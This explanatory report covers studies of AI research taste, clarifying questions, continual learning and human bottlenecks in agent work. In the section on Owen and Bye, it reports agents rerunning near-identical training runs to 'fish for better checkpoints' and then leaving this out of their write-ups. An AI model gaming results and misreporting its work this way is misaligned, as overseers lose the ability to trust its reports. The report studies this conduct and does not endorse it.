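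The choice of method affects which work gets picked. When the two predictors disagreed about which papers were most likely to gain many citations, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often as the articulated one. It also did better in 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen among competing texts. In another experiment, both predictors ranked stories that language models had written from the same prompt. Among the stories about a necromancer, the articulated predictor preferred a scene full of dialogue and rising action, while the full one preferred a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice. Spangher and colleagues suspect that training on written criteria would steadily push models towards stories like the one the articulated predictor preferred, but they have not yet run that training.

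### Judgements to leave to people

In the same paper, Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before handing a task to AI. If the gap is small, instructions and criteria are probably enough. If it is large and models can't learn the missing part from examples, they would leave the judgement to people.

The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch describe the extreme case, tasks they call "polimorphic". A social group keeps changing the standards for these tasks, so no fixed rule can describe how to do them well, and a person has to stay involved with the group to keep up. One example is writing a genuine love letter. If everyone started using the same perfect phrase, it would stop sounding sincere.

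One argument that AI systems lack taste is that standards change and a model falls behind once its training ends. That is a problem for slang or comedy, but developers can retrain a model, and some standards change slowly. In one check, Spangher and colleagues trained a predictor on older papers and tested it on newer ones, and the gap remained. What the predictor had learned beyond the written criteria was evidently still useful.

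The other argument is that in some work the author matters as much as the words. A machine could write a love letter that nobody could tell from a real one, and it would still not be what the recipient wanted. More training can't change that. But little knowledge work is like a love letter in this way, and Spangher and colleagues call it speculative to say that AI may never do well at such tasks.

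### Research taste, one decision at a time

Anthropic used its own staff's work to test Claude's research taste. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It then gave various Claude models the session up to the detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

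Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post that helped spread the result, gives 50 percent for Opus 4.7 and 60 percent for Mythos. With 129 cases, chance alone could move the 64 percent figure by about eight points either way.

The more serious limitation is that Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Almost any sensible alternative will look good beside a known mistake. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports a fairer check in a footnote. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and every decision resembles one of the two sets, the model would beat the researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions, which is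 presumably more often than they do.

The comparison suggests that models are improving, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. It also suggests that a researcher who is stuck could ask a model for a second opinion. It can't show that Claude would make a better lead researcher, and the judge might favour suggestions from other versions of Claude.

Models did less well in a test based on human judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers rate research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs of proposals, and most other models scored close to chance. The team estimates that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, Fable 5's score is only just distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the test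 covers only choosing among one model's ideas, and the best human ideas might be easier to recognise.

### Research taste over a whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the much larger task of answering the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and further computing power for experiments. A researcher from each original team, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper.

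The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents also had sensible ideas. The graders noted that the early hypotheses resembled the ones their own teams had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the first failures as conclusive and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

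The agents could also notice when something was wrong. When new results seemed to overturn the main finding of the tabular-data paper, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. A copy of the model acting as reviewer rejected every draft and made many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. But it listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them much alike, adding caveats when they should have changed the experiment. The caveats made the writing hard to read. The AI reviewer described one passage as "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

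In this case, the agents lacked a sense of proportion more than they lacked ideas or the ability to find faults. They couldn't tell which criticism required starting again, or how much evidence would justify abandoning a good hypothesis. The study's team disagrees about whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion.

The sample is small, at two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so the original setup probably didn't cause them.

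*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test with a numerical target. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

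Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 noticed it was doing this, since it described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them. Sol's write-up left them out.

When newer models tried the same task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having learned about the human method in training. They no longer needed to invent it, but neither fully matched its performance. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Carrying out a good idea can therefore be a bottleneck too, so a failed research project doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks taste.

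### Why the results can all be true

In Anthropic's comparison, a researcher had already chosen the problem, and Claude had to improve on one bad decision in a session that eventually recovered from it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to make every decision for six days, and nobody corrected them when they made a bad one. They were also expected to produce a publishable discovery, which is a harder standard because a suggestion can improve on a researcher's mistake and still fall far short of that.

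A clear score helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents ran many experiments and shared what they found. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents that Owen and Bye tested also had a score, but they had to come up with something new that could compete with a strong human invention. Their scores were also noisy enough that a useless method could look like progress.

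These tests also used different models, and better ones have since come out, so the results don't establish a single level of research taste for AI. But they suggest that models are better at finding faults and proposing a next step than at deciding what a whole project should become.

### Can models learn taste from people's choices?

Anthropic thinks research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving riddles. The strongest support comes from Spangher and colleagues, whose predictor learned unstated preferences in every field they studied. Their results also suggest that jokes are a poor precedent for research taste, because written criteria capture most of what makes people like a joke but leave out much more of what peer reviewers prefer.

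A developer can supply the missing information by training on past decisions, asking people to compare examples, or interviewing experts about what they value. Past decisions are plentiful for jokes and academic papers, but the consultancy might have only thirty old reports and no record of the findings its partners left out. It could start keeping that record, but would need years to collect as many examples as a popular web forum produces in a day.

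Asking people directly costs more, and people who know their choices are being studied tend to rely on reasons they can state. They also disagree with each other. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers discussed their differences and the team kept only the judgements it felt sure of. Restricting the test to proposals with clearly different scores raised agreement to 77 percent but left only 92 pairs, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one from scratch.

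Experts in other fields also seem to develop shared standards by talking about cases. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60 percent of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. An AI system might learn similarly from an editor who corrects its drafts and explains the corrections, if it could retain the lessons.

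A model that can recognise good work may still be unable to produce it. A model that predicts readers' votes can choose the best of twenty stories, but that doesn't help if all twenty are dull. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had this problem. Their AI reviewer rejected every draft, and they never wrote a better one. In principle, developers could use such a reviewer to train better research agents. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer can recognise a good one or rejects everything.

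### Does AI make work more alike?

Critics object that a model trained on many people's choices will learn the consensus and repeat it. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Developers often train a model to score highly with a learned judge while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of that training is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

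Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is the judge's score for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to open a story in two ways, and 60 percent of readers prefer the first. Under the usual way of turning preferences into scores, the first opening scores about 0.41 points higher. If β is 0.1, the trained model will use that opening 98 percent of the time, even though the judge's scores match the readers' preferences exactly.

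Real training rarely reaches this ideal result, and developers can choose a larger β or reward variety. Still, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found evidence of the effect in 2024. In their experiment, generative AI made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories as a group less varied. One editor's narrow taste does little harm because writers can go to another editor, but a model may be advising millions of people at once.

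The evidence that models can only repeat the consensus is weaker. Spangher and colleagues found that novelty was one of the qualities of texts that the full predictor rated much higher than the articulated predictor did, while overused idioms were common in texts that it rated much lower. A model can evidently learn that people like to be surprised. The agents in the Kirgis study also showed some originality. The paper on personas scored 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either paper received for any aspect of the work itself, though the graders still rejected it. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, seems to have built its "new" training method from older ones.

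A model's taste also depends on whose preferences the developer uses to train it. Among academic papers, the criteria that predict prizes agree only loosely with those that predict citations, so a model trained on a prize committee's choices would have different taste from one trained on citations. Several models trained on different preferences would produce more varied work than one model trained on everybody's.

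Both positions can be right, because a model may learn a group's taste very well and make everyone's work more alike as a result. How much that similarity matters depends on the work. It rarely matters if two audits or two routine contract clauses look the same. But if three oven makers ask the same system about Poland and get the same five findings, they may all try to win over the same repair engineers, and the advice will be worth less to each of them.

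## How do agents cope with unclear requests and unwritten knowledge?

A model with excellent taste would still open the Polish report with the wrong finding if nobody had told it that the board had already decided to enter Poland. A worker can fill a gap like this in four ways, whether it comes from an unclear request or from something nobody wrote down. She can ask the client, infer the answer from what similar clients usually want, look it up, perhaps in the minutes of an old meeting, or learn it over time by working with the client.

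AI agents infer readily. They ask much less readily unless someone prompts them to, and they are worst at learning over time.

### When a question is worth its cost

There is a simple rule for choosing between asking and guessing. Ask when

p × R > c

where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, R is the cost of redoing the work if it is, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose the consultant is 80 percent sure that "the Polish market" means restaurants. A wrong guess would mean five hours of rework, and asking takes 15 minutes. Guessing then costs 0.2 × 5 = 1 hour on average, four times as much as the question, so she should ask. If she were 95 percent sure, the two would cost the same.

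If the job raises twenty questions like this, asking them one at a time takes five hours, and the client may start to doubt that he needed a consultant. But the chance that all twenty guesses are correct is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If each wrong guess needs its own five hours of rework, guessing adds 20 hours on average, so asking is still much faster. If one five-hour revision can fix every mistake at once, guessing adds 4.9 hours on average, about as long as asking.

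When one revision fixes every wrong guess, it is also pointless to ask just one of the questions. With nineteen other guesses, a revision is almost certain anyway, so a single answer saves less than a minute on average. Once the consultant has the other nineteen answers, the last one is worth an hour again. In practice, a good consultant saves up her questions for one half-hour call, so each question takes much less time.

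The calculation is different for an AI agent. If it can redo the analysis overnight for a few dollars, R is mostly the time a person spends finding the mistake and explaining it. If that takes half an hour, a 20 percent risk of a mistake means an expected loss of six minutes, and the agent should guess. It should ask when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as an email to the wrong customer, or when nobody would spot the mistake before acting on it. This assumes the agent has noticed the gap, since otherwise it wouldn't know to estimate p.

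### What happens when instructions get shorter

Most tests of AI agents spell everything out, so the agents never face this choice. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, expert graders rated 89 percent of the requests as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore ran a side experiment with requests cut to an average of 42 percent of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, and struggled in particular to work out the context. The experiment covered only one model, now old, on an early version of the task set, so it is better evidence that short instructions hurt performance than of the size of the effect.

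Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a programming test built with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has 100 tasks drawn from real changes to twelve open-source programs. Each request is short and reads like a message from a colleague. One 549-character bug report describes a backlog that keeps growing on the live servers and seems to start after a certain kind of transaction, then asks someone to find the cause and fix it. A sample instruction from an older test, SWE-Bench Pro, is more than ten times as long and names the functions to write.

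Short requests leave many choices open, so the test's designers had to decide which ones should count as mistakes. In one task, the original programmer kept the steps of a process in a folder named "steps". An agent that names the folder "stages" should still pass. But an agent that invents a new login system when the program already has one should fail, because a senior engineer would have checked for one. An agent can learn much of a program's unwritten knowledge by reading its code, but would find it harder to learn the equivalent about a consultancy's clients.

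In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard. Its code worked correctly in 61.8 percent of runs, and in 39.3 percent it also met the standards for code quality. When Snorkel AI gave agents extra hints in an earlier round, they solved all but about five of the tasks. The hints supplied missing information but also included part of the investigation and design, so this result doesn't show that missing information was most of the problem. The count presumably includes any task that at least one agent solved, so it isn't comparable with one model's score.

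METR tried to measure messiness more generally in its 2025 paper on time horizons. It gave each task one point for each of 16 features of messy real-world work that the task had, such as limited resources, an unfamiliar situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Among tasks of similar length, success rates were about 8 percent lower for each extra point. Models were improving about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is encouraging for forecasts based on tidy tests. But the average score was only 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Only some of the features involve missing information, so the score doesn't separate out the difficulty caused by unclear requests.

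### Gaps that agents don't notice

To isolate the effect of missing information, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes one or two details from tasks that agents could already do. It counts a task as a success if at least one of three attempts works. On 100 altered tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100 percent to 47 percent. When the model could question a simulated user, the rate rose to 78 percent, recovering a bit more than half of the loss. This recovery is more informative than the size of the fall, which is partly a result of how the team chose the tasks. Half of them were ones that agents had consistently failed in trials once the details were gone.

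Pu and colleagues also compared ways of removing a detail. Replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because agents often confidently assumed the wrong meaning, while a deletion was sometimes easier to notice.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version had full instructions. In the others, the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. The team ran five models on four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs. The other versions gave these success rates:

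| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| The rules, such as which data is off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

To succeed, an agent had to finish the intended task and follow the intended rules. When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished the task in 77.5 percent of runs, about as often as with full instructions. But they broke at least one rule in 95 percent of runs, including every run that finished the task. In one scheduling task, the full instructions put certain data off limits, and the shortened version left out that ban.

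Agents unsurprisingly break rules nobody has told them about, especially as the researchers supplied tools that made it easy. But a lot of unwritten knowledge at work is like these rules. An agent with no goal has a reason to ask because it can't proceed, but if it doesn't know that the finance director dislikes long forecasts, it can produce a ten-year one that looks complete without anything prompting it to ask.

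The agents' questions followed this pattern. Nobody answered them during the experiment, but Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a full answer. When an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the same agent's result under full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for missing goals, above the 31.6 percent for ambiguous goals, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent for missing rules. These figures imply that agents asked in at least a quarter of the runs with missing goals, but in only about one in twenty of those with missing rules. So a client who says nothing about the goal may do better than one who describes it vaguely, if someone answers the agent's questions.

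The scaffold also affected how often agents asked. On three of the four scaffolds, they asked in 9 to 11 percent of the runs with incomplete instructions. On the fourth, NullClaw, the same five models asked in 27 percent.

### Asking at the right moment

Clarification can come too late to help an agent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents missing information at set points in a run, whether or not they had asked for it. On short tool-use tasks where the missing information was the goal, agents succeeded 40 percent of the time without clarification and 80 percent with full instructions. Telling them the goal a tenth of the way through the run raised success to 78 percent. Telling them at three-tenths raised it to only 50 percent, and by seven-tenths telling them made no difference.

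Information about inputs, such as which database to use, was still somewhat useful until about halfway through a task. After that, it could lower the success rate. Agents that received it nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 25 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for agents that never received it, though these figures are rough because the groups were small. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "a tenth of the way through" means after the first or second action, and in effect an agent should settle the goal before it starts.

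An agent can't settle everything before it starts work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, with no definition of quick. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the written request. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun. Similarly, the consultant might agree the goal with the client, then open the sales files and find two different definitions of a restaurant.

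Older models were bad at deciding when to ask questions. Gulati and colleagues gave three of them a tool for asking. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came about halfway through on average.

Models can adjust how many questions they ask when told how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and in others that the user was a busy executive. With the available user, it asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. With the busy executive, it asked 124, and the answers raised its progress by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added about 9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 did. Claude seems to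 have left out mainly its less useful questions when the user was busy, which is consistent with the ask-or-guess rule.

### How well current models ask

HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, tested four models on database and programming tasks. When given all the information they needed, the models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks. When they had to notice what information was missing and ask for it, they solved only 5 to 39 percent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 percent of the programming tasks.

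Part of this collapse is arithmetic, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent finds each gap 61 percent of the time, and the chances are independent, it will find all four gaps in a typical database task only about 14 percent of the time. The test is also stricter than most offices. The team rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing, and the simulated colleague answers only questions aimed directly at a gap, whereas a real colleague would probably try to help with a vague question.

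The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45 percent of one class of its failures on the database tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues blame the way developers test and train agents. If a test supplies complete instructions and checks only the final result, an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that asks. They built a measure that rewards good questions instead. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, R, is the share of gaps it asks about. The score is

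F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks fifty questions to find four out of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, for a combined score of only 14.5 percent. The team then trained a small open model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions in programming, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about when to ask, though the team used only 30 test tasks in each field.

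Newer models do far better. In late May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still put the best agents at around 30 percent. On 5 December, Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* showed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3 percent. The leaderboard doesn't label these figures, but most are exact multiples of one three-hundredth, so they look like the share of the 300 tasks solved. The scoring or the set-up has evidently changed since April, because Opus 4.6 now has 38.3 percent, up from about 24 in the original results. Even so, the best score is now about twice that of Opus 4.6. The leading models now do about as well when they have to ask for missing information as the April models did when they were given all of it.

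A stronger model isn't necessarily better at this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 61.3 percent on HiL-Bench, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 percent, but only 22.7 percent on Senior SWE-Bench, where Opus 5.5 scores 39.3 percent. Developers may have started training their models to ask, and two-thirds of the HiL-Bench tasks are public.

The gains may not carry over fully to ordinary work. HiL-Bench instructs agents to ask a knowledgeable colleague when they can't resolve something themselves, and the colleague replies at once and always knows the answer. Huang and colleagues reported in October that their agents seldom asked questions, though the study did not include the newest models. A firm can easily give its own agents a similar instruction, but it will find it harder to supply a colleague who always has time to answer.

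### The shop that kept giving discounts

From early 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent named Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Anthropic's chat system. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

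The shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, until one of them pointed out that they were almost all of its customers. The advice was clear, and Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

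Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database and a stock system that always displayed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and considers this one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less successful: discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but refunds tripled.

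Anthropic changed many things at once, and customers had also grown tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. But Anthropic's explanation of why the procedures worked is plausible. Anthropic compares them to a company's institutional memory, which keeps employees from repeating known mistakes. Claudius no longer had to remember that it had once sold cubes at a loss if it saw the purchase price every time.

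The stock system could only prevent mistakes that someone had foreseen. An employee proposed fixing the price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January, and both agents were willing to go ahead. Another employee then told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. Claudius could have found the law on the web, but it had no reason to look. It also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. These failures are of the same kind as those caused by missing rules in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, and more memory would not have prevented them.

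### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Claudius's trouble with discounts is a small example of what the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a huge bottleneck. In a 2025 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and replies to in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel describes trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He gave them short, self-contained writing tasks that should have suited them, and rated the results 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that the results stayed at 5, since an employee who began at that level would get better every week.

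Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model's abilities are fixed, and the user can only rewrite its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first wrong note and giving the next student written advice, which would never teach anyone to play, however good the advice became.

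Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad and he rewrites them. By about the fifth paragraph, it has picked up his preferences and starts to make good suggestions, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

Familiarity with a job can help even people a great deal. In its time-horizon paper, METR compared the programmers who maintained its own software with skilled outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The comparison covered only a few problems, but it gives an idea of how much time a worker would lose by starting every day as a newcomer. Epoch AI's October trial gave agents only the context a new employee would have, whereas an employee in her third year would know much more than was in the files.

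### What the substitutes can carry

Developers have several ways to make up for this. The simplest is a long context. The context is all the text a model can take into account at once, and it can now hold hundreds of thousands of words. The consultancy could put in all thirty of its old reports along with the partners' corrections, and the model would probably pick up the house style and some preferences nobody had stated. But the context can hold only what someone has recorded. A long-running job eventually outgrows it, as the shop did, and the model has to reread everything in each new session.

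Notes are more compact. An agent can write "keep forecasts to three years" in a file and read it before every job for that client. This works well for facts and decisions, as long as whoever writes the note knows what will matter later. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undoes an improvement they worked hard on together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the agent will see it before changing anything. That should help with a single decision, but it's much harder to write a note that conveys how to tell a promising market from a dull one.

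Retrieval means searching a large store of documents and adding the relevant passages to the context. The shop's customer database was useful in this way, and a consultancy could search twenty years of emails. But the agent must know there is something to search for, and with the onions it didn't. The emails may also never mention the finance director's dislike of long forecasts if everyone at the firm already knows.

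Further training can teach a model judgement that nobody has put into words. It did so for the predictors that Spangher and colleagues built, but those learned from far more examples than most firms will ever have. Training is also a slow way to update an agent. If a client changes its strategy on Tuesday, someone can give the agent a note by Wednesday, while a training run might happen only once a month.

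Together, these methods cover much of what an employee learns, and the shop's second phase suggests that they can make a bad worker passable. They are weakest on skills that are hard to describe and come up too rarely to provide many examples, which may be the skills that consultancy clients pay most for.

### The replies to Patel

Mowshowitz thinks the problem is mostly that Patel hasn't put in enough work. A firm may spend years training an employee before her work is worth her salary, and hardly anyone puts that much effort into an AI system, partly because a better model will be out in a few months. If the AI's drafts improve after Patel corrects a few paragraphs, he could save a set of corrected drafts and start every session with them. Mowshowitz also finds the saxophone comparison misleading, because a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as he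 likes, and can give the student tools.

Project Vend partly supports his view, since records and procedures fixed mistakes that advice had not. But it was mostly people at Anthropic and Andon Labs who noticed the problems and redesigned the system, so the shop improved because its supervisors learned. A firm that wants to spend less on supervision would need the agent to notice problems and redesign the system itself.

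Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that human learning is different in kind from AI learning. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, AI is worse at this because it learns less from each example and judges its own work less reliably. These are differences of degree, and AI is improving on both. For the podcast tasks, he thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, but nobody has turned that into an easy-to-use product.

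Greenblatt also argues that the bottleneck in most useful tasks is agents' confusion or lack of ability rather than poor learning. The October trial at Epoch AI fits this view, since a competent newcomer could have avoided GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit. For now, poor learning probably matters most in work where agents already produce decent first drafts.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about dates. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research. He imagines a clumsy version first, with developers retraining a model weekly and later daily on what its copies did at work. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the inability to learn this way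 is the kind of limitation that lasts until someone finds a trick. Patel expects dramatic effects once AI can do it, because a model could combine what all its copies learn in thousands of jobs, which no employee can do.

Retraining an agent on its experience depends on its ability to judge its own work. Suppose the oven maker accepts the Polish report without comment. The agent might conclude that ten-year forecasts are welcome, when the finance director actually stopped reading at the first chart. A daily training run would pass that conclusion on to every copy of the agent.

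## How far do checking and other human steps hold back the whole?

A person could stop the agent from learning the wrong lesson about ten-year forecasts by reading its notes before each training run. That might take ten minutes per client and would add another human step to a job the consultancy wanted to hand over completely. Most jobs that use AI have several steps like this. People answer the agent's questions, give it permission to act, read its drafts and approve the result, and the agent often has to wait for them.

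### What a faster agent can save

Computer designers met a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they asked how much extra processors would speed up a program if part of it had to run in sequence. Their answer, Amdahl's law, applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If AI makes a share p of the time go s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

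AI could do 32 of the 40 hours of work on the consultancy's report, so p is 0.8. An agent that works ten times as fast as the staff would make the whole job 3.6 times as fast, and one that works a hundred times as fast would make it 4.8 times as fast, close to the limit of five.

If people account for 80 percent of the elapsed time, even infinitely fast agents give a speed-up of only 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a five-day job takes four days. Halving the time people take, with the agents unchanged, would cut the job to three days. A firm in that position would gain more from quicker answers and approvals than from any new model.

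Taking people out doesn't remove all the waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes leaving AI agents to add features to his iPhone app overnight. One Claude session acted as manager and approved the plans, and two AI reviewers checked each change. The agents built 11 features in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26 percent of that time. The rest included software tests, builds and checks in a phone simulator. An infinitely fast model would therefore have made the night only about 1.35 times as productive, whereas a few changes to the process doubled the number of features built in the next run. The timings come from one developer on one night, and the AI agent that categorized the time estimated that about a tenth of it was misclassified.

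### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

In Anthropic's company-wide study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

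The ratio is less dramatic than it sounds. An agent can start helpers, called subagents, and the study adds up their hours, so a request that keeps ten subagents busy for an hour counts as ten hours. The ratio also assumes employees work 40 hours a week, and people at a fast-growing AI company may well work longer. Nor is an hour of agent time equivalent to an hour of human work, since an agent can spend it on an approach that fails.

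The most quoted figure is that agents spent 80 percent of the time waiting for people, but news reports differ on what it measures. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives it as a share of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, while the summary line above the same article calls it a share of the delays. That would be a much weaker finding, because the delays might be short. The Korean summary supports the first version, as does *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post for a company that sells software for approving agents' actions. The figure is therefore best read as the share of elapsed time that an agent spends waiting for the employee steering its session, not as a share of anyone's working day. The count of agent hours leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes. If the 80 percent includes them, lunch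 breaks and meetings will have pushed it up.

If Anthropic's employees ran one session at a time, putting the 80 percent into the formula would correctly show that faster agents could make the company at most 1.25 times as productive. But employees run several sessions at once, so the calculation doesn't hold. If each agent works for eight minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's attention, an employee with one agent handles five requests an hour and is free two-thirds of the time. With three agents, she is always busy and handles fifteen. With ten, she still handles fifteen, but each agent works for only eight minutes in every forty and spends the other 80 percent of its time waiting.

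In this example, faster agents would add nothing to her output, but taking a minute less over each answer would raise it by a third. However, she needs only three of her ten agents, and if idle agents cost almost nothing, their waiting does no harm. A high figure can therefore mean either that people are a severe bottleneck or that they start more agents than they need. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

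The figures on reading are better evidence that attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results:

| Staff | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
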